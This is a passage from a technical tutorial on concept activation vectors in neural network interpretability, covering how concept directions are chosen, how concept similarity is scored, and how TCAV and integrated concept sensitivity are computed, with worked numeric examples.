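The best direction depends on what we use it for. The separator is better for detecting whether an image is striped. In the two-activation case, it recovers c exactly, while measuring along (1, 0) gives c + n, so a bright plain photograph may score as high as a dark striped one.

To find out how stripes affect a prediction, we need to move the activations the way stripes would. Suppose the zebra logit equals the second activation, a₂. Adding stripes changes only a₁, so the logit does not depend on them, and the sensitivity along (1, 0) is 0. Along the separator, which is (0.707, −0.707) when scaled to length 1, the sensitivity is −0.707, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that stripes count against "zebra". Using the separator can also miss a real effect. If the logit is a₁ + a₂, stripes raise it and the sensitivity along (1, 0) is 1, but the sensitivity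 along the separator is 0.

Pahde and colleagues tested this on real networks, using images in which they controlled the concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds with particular parts. This gave them pairs of images that differed only in the concept, and they took the difference between each pair's activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine was. The support vector machine was better, however, at separating images with the concept from images without it.

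The first result follows partly from how the test is constructed, because the average over such pairs is itself a difference of means. But the test is still the relevant one for concept sensitivity, which is meant to describe what happens when the concept changes and little else does.

One part, such as the wings or the beak, defined each class of cartoon bird, and the other parts varied at random, so a network could recognise the class only by that part. For some birds defined by their wings, the support vector machine's direction nevertheless gave VGG16 a negative sensitivity to wings, because small negative contributions from irrelevant parts of the activations outweighed the positive ones from the wings. The difference of means gave a positive sensitivity. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means for measuring sensitivity and separators for detecting concepts,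 for example when building a concept bottleneck on top of a trained network.

The difference of means seems a sensible default, but it removes only noise that is unrelated to the concept. It keeps anything else the positive examples share, such as the pastures in horse photographs. A different formula can't fix this problem, because it comes from the probe dataset.

Second, separators are not always the better detectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with the support vector machine on eight large image classifiers, using 60 positive and 60 random images per vector. FastCAV was more accurate on held-out images in 44% of cases and the support vector machine in 37%; they tied in the rest. With so many activations and so few examples, a separator can easily fit chance features of the training images. But FastCAV sometimes fails where a separator works. At one layer of a vision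 transformer, it scored 55% on a concept for which the support vector machine scored 95%.

The two vectors were usually fairly similar in that comparison, with an average cosine similarity between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network. This is probably because most examples are support vectors in such large spaces, so the support vector machine also uses nearly the whole dataset. But a cosine similarity of 0.85 is still an angle of about 32 degrees, which is enough to reverse the sign of a weak sensitivity, so it is worth checking whether both vectors lead to the same conclusion.

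### Choosing a layer

A concept vector belongs to one layer, so the analyst also has to choose which layer to use. Kim and colleagues fitted classifiers to detect concepts at each layer of an image classifier and compared their accuracy. Simple concepts such as colours were easy to detect throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to detect in later layers. This fits the common view that early layers of image classifiers respond to edges and colours, and later layers combine these into parts and objects.

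Textures fall somewhere in between. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and computed vectors for texture concepts after every pass through the training data, at the end of each of its four blocks of layers. The early and middle blocks were more likely to represent textures well than the last one. However, the best layer for one texture may be a poor choice for another. When they ranked the textures within each block by how early in training and how accurately a vector could detect them, "wave" came first in the first block and second in the next, but 32nd in the last, whereas "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

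It is therefore worth checking earlier layers before concluding that a network never learned a concept. Later layers, though, have the advantage of being fewer steps from the prediction.

It makes sense to fit the vector at several layers spread through the network, discard the layers where held-out accuracy is close to chance, and report the results for all the rest. Reporting only the layer with the most striking explanation would be misleading, because results from different layers can conflict.

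### What high accuracy shows

The accuracy in step 5 has to come from held-out examples, because in a space with 100,352 dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always separate 60 positive images from 60 negative ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. Kim and colleagues warn that a random set of images also produces a vector. A classifier fitted to random labels should do no better than guessing on new images.

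The test set should also contain similar numbers of positives and negatives, because accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026, *α-TCAV*). With 50 striped images and 950 random ones, for example, a classifier that never predicts "striped" is still 95% accurate.

Even if the vector classifies such a test set with high accuracy, it may represent the background, or later layers may ignore it. Experiments by Pahde and colleagues showed that accuracy is also a poor guide to which method gives the right direction for measuring sensitivity.

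Layers also differ in size, which complicates comparing accuracy between them. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Concept Activation Regions* that linear separation is easier in the early layers of their networks partly because those layers have more activations. In their last layers, the number of activations was comparable to the number of examples, and linear classifiers often did worse. A drop in accuracy towards the end of a network may therefore reflect smaller layers as well as a change in what they represent.

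Low accuracy is ambiguous too. The layer may not encode the concept, the examples may be too few or badly chosen, or the layer may encode the concept in a way that a linear classifier can't detect.

### Concepts with several clusters

Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate the last possibility with a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. To classify well, its last layer has to separate the four animals from one another, but it doesn't have to place the striped animals on one side and the plain ones on the other.

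Suppose tigers cluster around (0, 0), zebras around (4, 4), lions around (4, 0) and cows around (0, 4). A straight line can cut off any one corner of this square, so a linear classifier can recognise each animal. But no straight line separates the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the plain ones (lions and cows). The difference of means gives no direction either, because both groups average (2, 2) and the difference is (0, 0). The same would happen if the striped images formed a ring around the plain ones.

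Crabbé and van der Schaar propose representing such a concept by a region instead of a direction. Their method compares a point with each example using a kernel, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. The usual choice is e^(−(γd)²), where d is the distance and γ sets how quickly the value falls. The concept density at a point is the average kernel value for the positive examples minus the average for the negatives. A positive density means the positive examples are more concentrated there than the negatives.

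With γ = 0.5, one example at each corner, and a new image at (1, 1), the kernel value is 0.607 for the tiger, 0.011 for the zebra, and 0.082 for both the lion and the cow. The density is (0.607 + 0.011)/2 − 0.082, or about 0.23, so the image counts as striped. At (3, 1), near the lion, the density is −0.23. All the points with positive density could serve as the concept activation region, but computing the density requires comparing each new image with every example. To avoid this, the method draws the region's boundary with a support vector machine that uses the same kernel and keeps only the support vectors.

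They tested this on networks that recognise handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones on new examples, especially in the later layers. The kernel classifiers averaged 93% accuracy in the bird network's last layer before the output.

However, this does not show that the networks represent these concepts independently of their classes. Crabbé and van der Schaar deliberately chose concepts that follow from the class, such as "contains a loop" for handwritten digits. By the last layers, each digit tends to have its own cluster, so a flexible classifier can learn which clusters belong to digits with loops. It would then detect loops very accurately even if the network had kept no information about loops beyond the digit's identity. Testing the classifier on loops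 in shapes that are not digits would help distinguish the two explanations.

Regions also take more computation than vectors and are harder to use. Accuracy on the digits kept improving up to about 200 examples per set, whereas Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend 60 for a vector. The user also has to choose a kernel, and a bad choice can overfit; one kernel was perfect on the training examples but did worse than the usual one on new examples. Computing the density requires a comparison with every stored example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar limited each set to 250 examples.

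Most importantly, a region has no single direction to move in. The gradient of the density gives a local concept vector pointing to where the concept is more concentrated, but this vector differs between images. In the square, it points towards the tigers at (1, 1) and in the opposite direction, towards the zebras, at (3, 3). We can still compute a sensitivity for each image, but "more striped" means "more like a tiger" for one image and "more like a zebra" for another.

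A region is therefore worth using only if it detects the concept clearly better than a vector does on held-out examples. A vector may often be enough. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear classifier to detect the five grades of prostate cancer in a network that predicts deaths from the disease, and it was 90 to 100% accurate. If a concept forms a few separate clusters, another option is to split it, for example into tiger stripes and zebra stripes, and find a vector for each.

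## Measuring concept similarity

A concept vector lets us score how strongly a new input shows the concept. We pass the input through the network up to the chosen layer and compare its activations there with the vector. The three usual scores are the projection, the cosine similarity and the probe's probability, and they can rank the same inputs differently.

### Projection, cosine and probability

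The projection is the dot product a·v, where a is the input's list of activations and v is the concept vector scaled to length 1. It measures how far the activations lie along the concept's direction. The cosine similarity is the projection divided by the length of a. It depends only on the angle between a and v, and runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The probe, with weights w and bias b, computes a probability using the logistic regression formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b))).

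The table shows scores for four photographs of zebras, using the concept vector for "striped" from the six-image example, (3, −1)/√10. The probability is calculated from the FastCAV boundary in that example, 3a₁ − a₂ = 6, so w·a + b is 3a₁ − a₂ − 6.

| Image | Activations | Length | Projection | Cosine | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 5.00 | 2.85 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
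| C | (6, 1) | 6.08 | 5.38 | 0.88 | over 0.999 |
| D | (4.6, 2) | 5.02 | 3.73 | 0.74 | 0.997 |

For image A, the projection is (3 × 4 − 1 × 3)/√10 = 2.85, and dividing by A's length of 5 gives a cosine of 0.57.

B ranks first by cosine similarity but last by projection, because its activations are just 18 degrees from the concept vector but are short. A's activations are 55 degrees from the vector but 2.5 times as long as B's, so their projection onto it is larger.

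The projection doesn't measure activation at right angles to the concept vector, so an image at (3, 0) would also score 2.85, although its activations are quite different from A's. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so doubling all of A's activations would leave its cosine at 0.57 but raise its projection to 5.69, above C's.

The probability ranks images in the same order as the projection if both use the same direction, but it is nearly the same for images far from the boundary, such as C and D. It also depends on the size of the weights. Halving w and b doesn't move the boundary but lowers A's probability from 0.95 to 0.82. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that logistic regression could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 of their concepts. Without a penalty on large weights, the weights then keep growing during fitting, so the probabilities depend mostly on when it stopped.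 A probe trained on equal numbers of striped and plain images will also give probabilities that are too high for a collection where stripes are rare.

The projection is the natural choice when the amount of the concept matters. For example, *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) uses it to place sentences on a scale from negative to positive. The cosine is better when the length of the activations varies for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as the contrast of a photograph. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses the cosine because the methods it compares use different sets of texts, whose activations may differ in length.

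However, the cosine also depends on which point we treat as zero. If we subtract the average of the six original images, (2.5, 1.5), from each zebra's activations, the cosines become 0.45 for A, 0 for B, 0.98 for C and 0.85 for D. B is now last, as it is by projection. The projections all fall by 1.90, so their order doesn't change. B lies exactly on the boundary between striped and random images, so its original cosine of 0.95 was misleading. Subtracting an average before using cosines is therefore worthwhile, especially in layers where all the activations are positive.

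A similarity score also needs a baseline. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, puts the typical cosine between unrelated directions at about 0.017 in a 7-billion-parameter language model. A cosine of 0.1 can therefore be far from chance. But real activations are not random directions, so inputs without the concept are a better baseline.

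When we compare concepts, it matters that their cosines can have different averages and spreads, as Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Stories to Features*. They subtract each concept's average over a reference set and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with "striped", where the average is 0.25, and 0.20 with "dotted", where the average is 0.05. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for both, the image is one standard deviation above average for stripes and three for dots.

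### Sorting images by concept

Kim and colleagues sorted images by their cosine similarity to a concept vector. The three stripe images most similar to a vector for "CEO" showed pinstripes, and the three necktie images most similar to a vector for "model women" all showed women. None of the sorted images had been used to find the vectors. Kim and colleagues use such rankings to check informally that a vector represents the intended concept and to find biases in the examples that define it.

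The check is better at finding a bad vector than at confirming a good one. Empty pastures at the top of a ranking for "horse" would reveal a bad vector, but horses in pastures would not show whether the vector represents horses or pastures. The pinstripes suggest that the "CEO" vector responds to business clothing, but are no evidence that it represents anything else about being a CEO. A sorted collection should therefore include images that show the concept's usual surroundings without the concept. It also helps to look at the middle and bottom of the ranking, since a vector may rank a few obvious cases correctly and the others almost at random.

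Scherbakov and colleagues did something similar for 1,036 concepts in language models. They paired each concept with an opposite, such as honesty with deception, and took the difference between the average activations for generated stories about each as the concept's vector. They then ranked 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text by cosine similarity to each vector, and had another language model check the highest-ranked ones. It confirmed at least one real example of every concept in each of the three model families tested, and at least 64 examples for about 90% of the concepts. The vectors can therefore find examples of concepts in text quite unlike the generated stories. But the test covered only the extremes of each ranking, so it doesn't show how many examples the vectors missed.

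For text, a ranking may also reflect little more than vocabulary. Gangloff computed vectors for 201 mathematical concepts, such as "group" and "metric space", from texts a language model had written about them. Projections onto these vectors separated texts about a concept from other texts with a score of 0.72 to 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing. The same procedure applied to word counts scored 0.98. A vector can therefore sort texts reasonably well even if it represents only the words they contain, so a comparison with word counts is useful.

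### Where the concept appears

Many layers keep separate activations for different parts of an input. We can score each part to make a concept map, which is a heatmap of where the network represents the concept.

Suppose image C's activations are the averages over four patches, whose activations are (12, 0), (8, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 1). The patches' projections are 11.38, 7.27, 2.21 and 0.63, so the map is brightest at the first patch. These projections average 5.38, which is the projection of the whole image. Four patches with identical activations of (6, 1) would give the same average but a uniform map.

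This calculation needs a vector with one entry per channel (one for each number the layer computes at every position), but the standard vector for a 7 by 7 grid has 49 entries per channel. *ConEx* averages the 49 entries for each channel, scores each position with the resulting vector and sets negative scores to zero. It then divides by the highest score that the average positive example reaches, so that maps of different concepts and images are comparable. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) instead trains a linear classifier on individual positions, using images with the locations of body parts marked.

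Maps are also possible for concepts defined in words. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) draws a small red circle on the image at each of 49 locations in turn. It embeds each version with CLIP and computes the cosine between that embedding and the concept's text embedding. A high cosine suggests that the concept is inside the circle.

But a bright spot doesn't prove that the concept is there, because the activations at one position can depend on a large part of the image. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested a network for bird photographs in which each position sees only 33 by 33 pixels. Even so, the peak for a concept fell within a strict distance limit of the right body part only 42% of the time. This rose to 48% when the training labels described each photograph instead of the species. The coarse grid accounts for some of the errors,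 but the network may also have learned to predict some concepts from the wrong part of the bird.

### Strong signals in a few tokens

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of text. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that most tokens showing a concept, such as those covering a car, don't score high for it. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens that people had labelled as showing a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from inputs without it. In one photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the region that scored high for "animal" also scored high for "person", although nobody was in the picture.

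Most images with a concept contained at least one token with a very high score for that concept. Goldberg and colleagues call such tokens SuperActivators, and predict that a concept is present if the highest token score is above a threshold. They evaluated this rule by F1, which is close to 1 only if a detector finds most of the inputs with the concept and wrongly flags few others. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the rule had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly whether the concept was present. On GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled with emotions, its F1 was 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative.

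Detection usually worked best when only the top 5 to 10% of the labelled tokens exceeded the threshold. A detector that uses an image's maximum token score needs a strict threshold because a single token can cause a false detection. With a threshold at the 98th percentile, each token without the concept has a 2% chance of exceeding it. If an image had 100 such tokens with independent scores, the chance that at least one would exceed the threshold would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The real figure would be lower because scores within an image are not independent.

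Goldberg and colleagues attribute the extreme scores to how tokens exchange information. In their simplified model, each layer changes token i's score from sᵢ to sᵢ + λΣⱼαᵢⱼsⱼ, where the weights αᵢⱼ are proportional to e^(γsᵢsⱼ) and add up to 1. High-scoring tokens therefore take more from other high-scoring tokens. For example, if λ = 1, γ = 0.5, and eight tokens have scores of 0 (six of them), 1 and 2, these scores become 0.38, 1.68 and 3.09 after one layer. The gap between the top two scores grows from 1 to 1.40, more than the gap between the lower two, which grows from 1 to 1.31. With enough layers, the relative differences between the high scores would shrink again, but the networks they tested have too few layers for that.

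The finding held for images and text, but not for every kind of concept vector. The choice of threshold made little difference for concepts from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe activations using only a few directions at a time. This is probably because their training already makes most scores zero. The method also needs labelled examples to set each concept's threshold, although a threshold that let through a fixed 10% of labelled tokens still beat the best alternative on seven of eight datasets.

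### Similarity between two concept vectors

We can also compute the cosine between two concept vectors, which measures how similar their directions are rather than whether either concept is present in an input. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' study, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine of 0.44. If both vectors have length 1, moving an input one unit along "sink" raises its projection onto "toilet" by 0.44.

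These cosines often make intuitive sense. Schwalbe found that the vectors for "hand" and "arm" were close, as were those for "foot" and "leg", while the vector for "eye" was the most different from the others. But the choice of negative examples can also make vectors similar. In the earlier hair example, random negatives gave (5, 2) for brown hair and (5, −2) for black hair. The cosine between them is 21/29, or 0.72, because both vectors mostly represent "hair". High similarity can also be a sign of entanglement, where a vector found for one concept responds to another.

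The cosine between two vectors meant to represent the same concept measures how reproducible the direction is. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors computed from eight stories for each side of a concept separated new stories well, but the cosine between two such vectors from different stories was only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories per side, it was over 0.99. Two vectors for the same concept can therefore look quite different because they were computed from too few examples, even if the examples come from the same source.

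The cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't show that one concept includes another, as "group" includes "abelian group" in mathematics. Gangloff therefore also measured how high texts about one concept score on the other's vector, which can differ by direction. Texts about the narrower concept should score higher on the broader one than the other way around, but this held for only 54 to 59% of pairs, which is not clearly better than chance. The scores did fall steadily as concepts became less closely related.

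Concept vectors from different networks can't be compared directly, because the networks' activations don't correspond. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) ran the same 200 images through two networks and computed the cosine similarity between each image's activations and the concept's vector in each network. They then correlated the two lists of similarities. They concluded that three object detectors had learned similar concepts at about the same relative depth.

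### Similarity to example images

Another option is to compare an input with examples of each concept instead of using a vector. CoProNN, which Chiaburu and colleagues tested on images of wild bees, uses generated images called prototypes as the examples. From a pool of prototypes and random images, it finds the ten whose activations are nearest to those of the new image. A concept's score is the share of these neighbours that belong to it, averaged over several sets of random images.

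With the six images from the running example and three neighbours instead of ten, A scores 2/3 for "striped", while C and D both score 1. The score is easy to explain, because we can show the neighbours, but it doesn't reflect that C is further along the concept vector than D. The shares also can't add up to more than 1, so a high score for one concept leaves less for the others. The bee *Andrena bicolor* is both fuzzy orange and shiny brown, but CoProNN reported only one of these, with high confidence.

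Chiaburu and colleagues compared each method's scores with the concepts that a class really has. For zebras, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.94 for CoProNN and 0.07 for Kim and colleagues' sensitivity-based score. This comparison favours CoProNN because it measures how well a method describes the animal, whereas the sensitivity score is meant to show what the prediction depends on. In a study with 75 people, those who saw CoProNN's explanations classified an average of 8.24 of 10 bees correctly, against 8.05 for those who saw only the network's predictions. The standard error of this difference is about 0.34, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

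### Why two images are similar

Image search and face recognition rely on the similarity between two images' activations. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić et al., 2026) splits this similarity into contributions from concepts. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to write each image's activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors, a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … To measure a concept's contribution, the method removes the concept from the first image and records how much the similarity falls, does the same for the second image, and adds the two results.

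If the similarity is the dot product and the concept pieces add up exactly to the activations, the contributions of all the concepts add up to twice the similarity. Removing concept i from the first image's activations, a, lowers the dot product with the second image's activations, b, by uᵢvᵢ·b. These reductions add up to a·b over all the concepts, because the pieces uᵢvᵢ add up to a. The reductions from removing each concept from b also add up to a·b.

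For example, images A and C from the table have a dot product of 4 × 6 + 3 × 1 = 27. We can write both in terms of the "striped" vector, (3, −1)/√10, and the direction at right angles to it, (1, 3)/√10. Stripes then contribute 15.3 to the dot product and the other direction contributes 11.7, so stripes account for 57% of the similarity.

This completeness result doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful, since the contributions in the example add up even though the second direction has no meaning. The result also doesn't cover cosine similarity or distance, so Roberts and colleagues tested whether a linear regression could predict these from the contributions. With 1,500 concepts, the regression explained 94% of the variation in cosine similarity and 87% in distance on new pairs of images. With 2,000 concepts, the predictions failed completely, probably because there were only 2,400 training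 pairs to fit 2,000 coefficients.

For a striped shirt and a striped blouse, the largest contribution to their similarity came from a concept that the researchers identified as stripes. Other concepts seemed to represent the neckline and the contrast between the garment and the background. An analyst could use this to see that a clothing search relies partly on backgrounds. Roberts and colleagues also used the contributions to search for pairs of images that are similar for the same reason. Starting from two striped shirts, they found other striped shirts, while matching on the overall similarity score also returned plain ones.

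### When a concept is present but unused

As in the earlier zebra example, later layers may not use a concept even if the input has a high similarity score for it. In Huang and Chang's shape-counting network, a linear classifier could recover the count from the summary list with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers. The network computes its answer from this list, yet transplanting the list between images changed the answer only when done in the final layers.

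*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear classifiers could recover many facts about a puzzle from the activations, but removing the directions they had found did about as little damage as removing random ones. The networks may still have used those facts, since the same information may also have been available along other directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes the same pattern in brains, where an object's category can be read from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

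In the running example, image C has the highest projection onto "striped", but we calculated that projection without using the zebra logit. To find out whether the logit rises or falls along the concept vector, we need its derivative in that direction at each image.

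## Measuring concept sensitivity

Concept sensitivity is the directional derivative of a class logit along a concept vector. Kim and colleagues define it for an input x as

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f and h are again the parts of the network before and after the chosen layer, ∇h is the gradient of the logit, and v is the concept vector scaled to length 1. The dot product follows from the limit because a small step εv changes each activation by εvᵢ. If the logit's slope for that activation is gᵢ, the logit changes by about εgᵢvᵢ. Adding up these changes and dividing by ε gives the sum of gᵢvᵢ, and the approximation becomes exact as ε shrinks to zero.

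We pass the input forward through the network, backpropagate from the logit to get the gradient at the chosen layer, and take that gradient's dot product with the concept vector v. The gradient doesn't depend on the concept, so one backward pass per image is enough for any number of concepts.

Suppose the later layers compute the zebra logit for the four zebra photographs as 5a₁ − 0.5a₁² + a₂. The gradient is then (5 − a₁, 1), so the logit rises with a₁ until a₁ reaches 5 and falls after that. The "striped" vector is still (3, −1)/√10. At image A, the gradient is (1, 1) and the sensitivity is (3 × 1 − 1 × 1)/√10 = 0.63.

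| Image | Activations | Projection | Zebra logit | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 2.85 | 15.00 | (1, 1) | 0.63 |
| B | (2, 0) | 1.90 | 8.00 | (3, 1) | 2.53 |
| C | (6, 1) | 5.38 | 13.00 | (−1, 1) | −1.26 |
| D | (4.6, 2) | 3.73 | 14.42 | (0.4, 1) | 0.06 |

Ranking the images by sensitivity reverses their order by projection. Image C is the most striped, but its logit is already past its peak, so adding stripes would lower the logit. Image B is the least striped, and adding stripes would raise its logit the most.

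### The TCAV score

One sensitivity explains one prediction. To explain a whole class, Kim and colleagues count how often the sensitivity is positive, a method they call Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV:

TCAV score = (inputs of the class with S(x) > 0) / (all inputs of the class)

The sensitivity is positive for A, B and D, so the score for "striped" and "zebra" is 3/4. In two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that red was important for "fire engine", Siberian huskies for "dogsled" and, more troublingly, women for "apron".

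A score near 1 means a small step towards the concept would raise the logit for nearly every input of the class. A score near 0 means the step would lower it for nearly every input, which is different from having no effect. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, obtained a score of 0.0002 for the concept "zigzagged" and the class "zebra". Taken at face value, this means zigzags are evidence against "zebra" for nearly every zebra image.

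Schnoor and colleagues describe a score near 0.5 as neutral, but it can arise in two ways. The sensitivities may be tiny, with more or less random signs, or the concept may matter a lot but raise the logit for half the inputs and lower it for the other half. A histogram of the sensitivities would distinguish the two cases.

A score of 0.9 means that the sensitivity is positive for 90% of the inputs, though it could be tiny for all of them. Several concepts can each score 0.9 for the same class, so the score does not mean that a concept is 90% responsible for the predictions. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) give the example of "grass" and "dimples", which might have the same score for "golf ball" even if one of them contributes far more.

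In the running example, B and D count equally towards the score although B's sensitivity is 40 times larger. D's sensitivity can also change sign with the method used to find the vector. With the support vector machine's vector for the same six images, (2, −1)/√5, D's sensitivity is −0.09 and the TCAV score drops to 0.5. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* shows that, for a fixed input, the standard deviation of the sensitivity is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples used to compute the vector. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes four times as many examples.

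The mean sensitivity does take size into account. Here it is 0.49, mostly because of B; the mean of the other three is −0.19. Both numbers are worth reporting, along with the spread.

At the last layer before the output, a single concept vector v can only give a TCAV score of 0 or 1. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove this for any layer followed only by a linear calculation. The logit is then w·a + b, so the gradient is w for every input and the sensitivity is always w·v. A score of 1 therefore shows only that w·v is positive, however small it is.

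Aslam and colleagues use this result to estimate the score at nearby layers from the sign of w·v, which they compute once instead of running every image of a class through the network. They measure the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference between their TCAV scores. With the difference of means as the concept vector, agreement with the last layer was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before it. The estimate is useful for a quick check, but an average error of up to 0.25 is too large for comparing concepts whose scores are close.

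Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept as a region, which has no single direction to move in, so they replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's inputs that lie inside the region. If we treat the striped side of the boundary 3a₁ − a₂ = 6 as the region, it contains A, C and D, and the share is again 0.75. But this score measures how common the concept is in the class, not whether the prediction depends on it, so it counts C, for which more stripes lower the logit, and leaves out B, for which they raise it most.

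### Grading diabetic eye disease

Kim and colleagues also computed TCAV scores for their network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors associate with that grade had high scores, and an unrelated sign had a low score.

The results for grade 1, the mild form, differed from medical practice. Microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did HMA, another category of aneurysms more typical of grade 2. The network also graded many mild cases as moderate. After seeing the scores, the doctor advising the team said she would like to reduce the weight the network gives HMA for grade 1.

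The high TCAV score for grade 1 is consistent with the error but doesn't fully explain it. The score means that HMA raises the mild logit, which by itself would make the network less likely to call a mild case moderate. HMA could still cause the error if it raises the moderate logit by more. To check, we could subtract the sensitivity of the mild logit from that of the moderate logit for each misgraded image. If the difference is positive, a little more HMA pushes that image further towards the wrong grade. The same subtraction is useful whenever a network confuses two classes, because the prediction depends on which logit is larger.

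*Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) computed the scores with 20 different sets of negative images per concept, to make sure the results didn't depend on one random choice of images.

### Adding up effects along a path

The stripes already in image C may have contributed a lot to the "zebra" logit before it reached its peak. The image's sensitivity measures only how the logit would change if we added a little more of the concept, so it doesn't show that those stripes count against "zebra".

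This problem is often called saturation. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a high derivative doesn't show how much of the prediction is due to the concept. Moving along the concept vector might raise the predicted probability from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

Their solution, integrated conceptual sensitivity, adds up the effects between a baseline and the input. It has four steps.

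1. Choose a baseline a′, such as the activations for a black image.
2. Measure how far the input's activations, a, lie from the baseline along the concept vector, (a − a′)·v.
3. Compute the concept sensitivity at many points on the straight line from a′ to a, and average the results.
4. Multiply the distance by the average.

Schrouff and colleagues also propose a baseline that removes only the concept. They construct it by moving the activations back along the concept vector to the boundary of the concept classifier. The line from baseline to input then runs along the vector, so the result is the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline.

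In the running example, this takes C back 3.48 units from (6, 1) to (2.7, 2.1), where the zebra logit is about 11.96. The sensitivity is 1.87 at (2.7, 2.1) and −1.26 at C, and it averages 0.30 along the path. The integrated sensitivity is therefore 0.30 × 3.48, or about 1.04, which equals the difference between the two logits, 13 − 11.96. C's stripes have raised its zebra logit by about 1, although more stripes would lower it.

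The same calculation gives 1.0 for A and 1.6 for D. D is close to the peak, so its ordinary sensitivity is almost zero, even though it has gained the most from its stripes. B has the highest ordinary sensitivity, but its integrated sensitivity is 0 because it lies exactly on the boundary and has no stripes to remove.

The results depend on the baseline. With (0, 0) as the baseline, C ranks first at 8.5, just ahead of D at 8.4, and B rises from 0 to 6.6. An analyst should therefore choose a baseline with a clear meaning and try at least one other.

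For their main test, Schrouff and colleagues used images of bars that were red or green and vertical or horizontal. They trained a small network to recognise the orientation, which it did perfectly on new images. Colour was unrelated to orientation, so it should not have mattered, but the TCAV score for colour passed the usual significance test in two of the three layers. Across repeated concept vectors, scores for irrelevant concepts tended to be close to either 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. In the example images, the integrated sensitivity, measured as a change in predicted probability, was close to zero for colour and about 50% or −50% for orientation, depending on which way the bar pointed. Integrated sensitivity had the same advantage on images of objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds.

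The method also gave a more useful ranking for the class "basketball". The ball, the hoop, the floor and the players' jerseys all had TCAV scores of 1, while the scores for race and gender were 0.91 and 0.85. By integrated sensitivity, the ball came first, then the hoop, then the floor and the jerseys. The race and gender vectors had no more effect than vectors computed from shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the network unbiased. The classifier used to compute the race vector was only 75% accurate, so the vector may have been too inaccurate to detect an effect.

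Integrated sensitivity needs good concept vectors. When the researchers cut the number of concept examples per activation from 30 to 0.1, the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant concepts shrank from 45% to 15%. Creating more examples by flipping the images and varying their colours helped.

They then asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time with no explanation, 65% with global explanations for the class, and 82% with both global and local explanations. The images included many odd cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey, and an explanation of the whole class is of limited use for these. Still, the result suggests that scores for individual images are worth showing.

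De Santis and colleagues use the same idea to combine a concept's importance with its location. They first compute how much each activation in a layer contributes to the logit along a path from all zeros. They then give more weight to the channels that have large entries in the concept vector, and to the positions where a concept map is bright. The sum of these weighted values is the concept's contribution to that prediction, and its average over many images is a global score. In a controlled experiment where they knew the right explanation, their method came closer to it than TCAV did. However, the contributions of different concepts don't add up to the prediction, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" share many of the same activations.

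### Taking a finite step

Concept sensitivity measures the effect of an infinitely small step, which may differ from the effect of a noticeable one. For D, the sensitivity is 0.06, but the logit peaks only 0.07 units away along the concept vector, so a step of one unit goes past the peak and changes the logit by about −0.39. The same step changes the logit by 0.18 for A, 2.08 for B and −1.71 for C. The logit rises for only two of the four images, so the share of positive effects is 0.5, compared with 0.75 for positive sensitivities.

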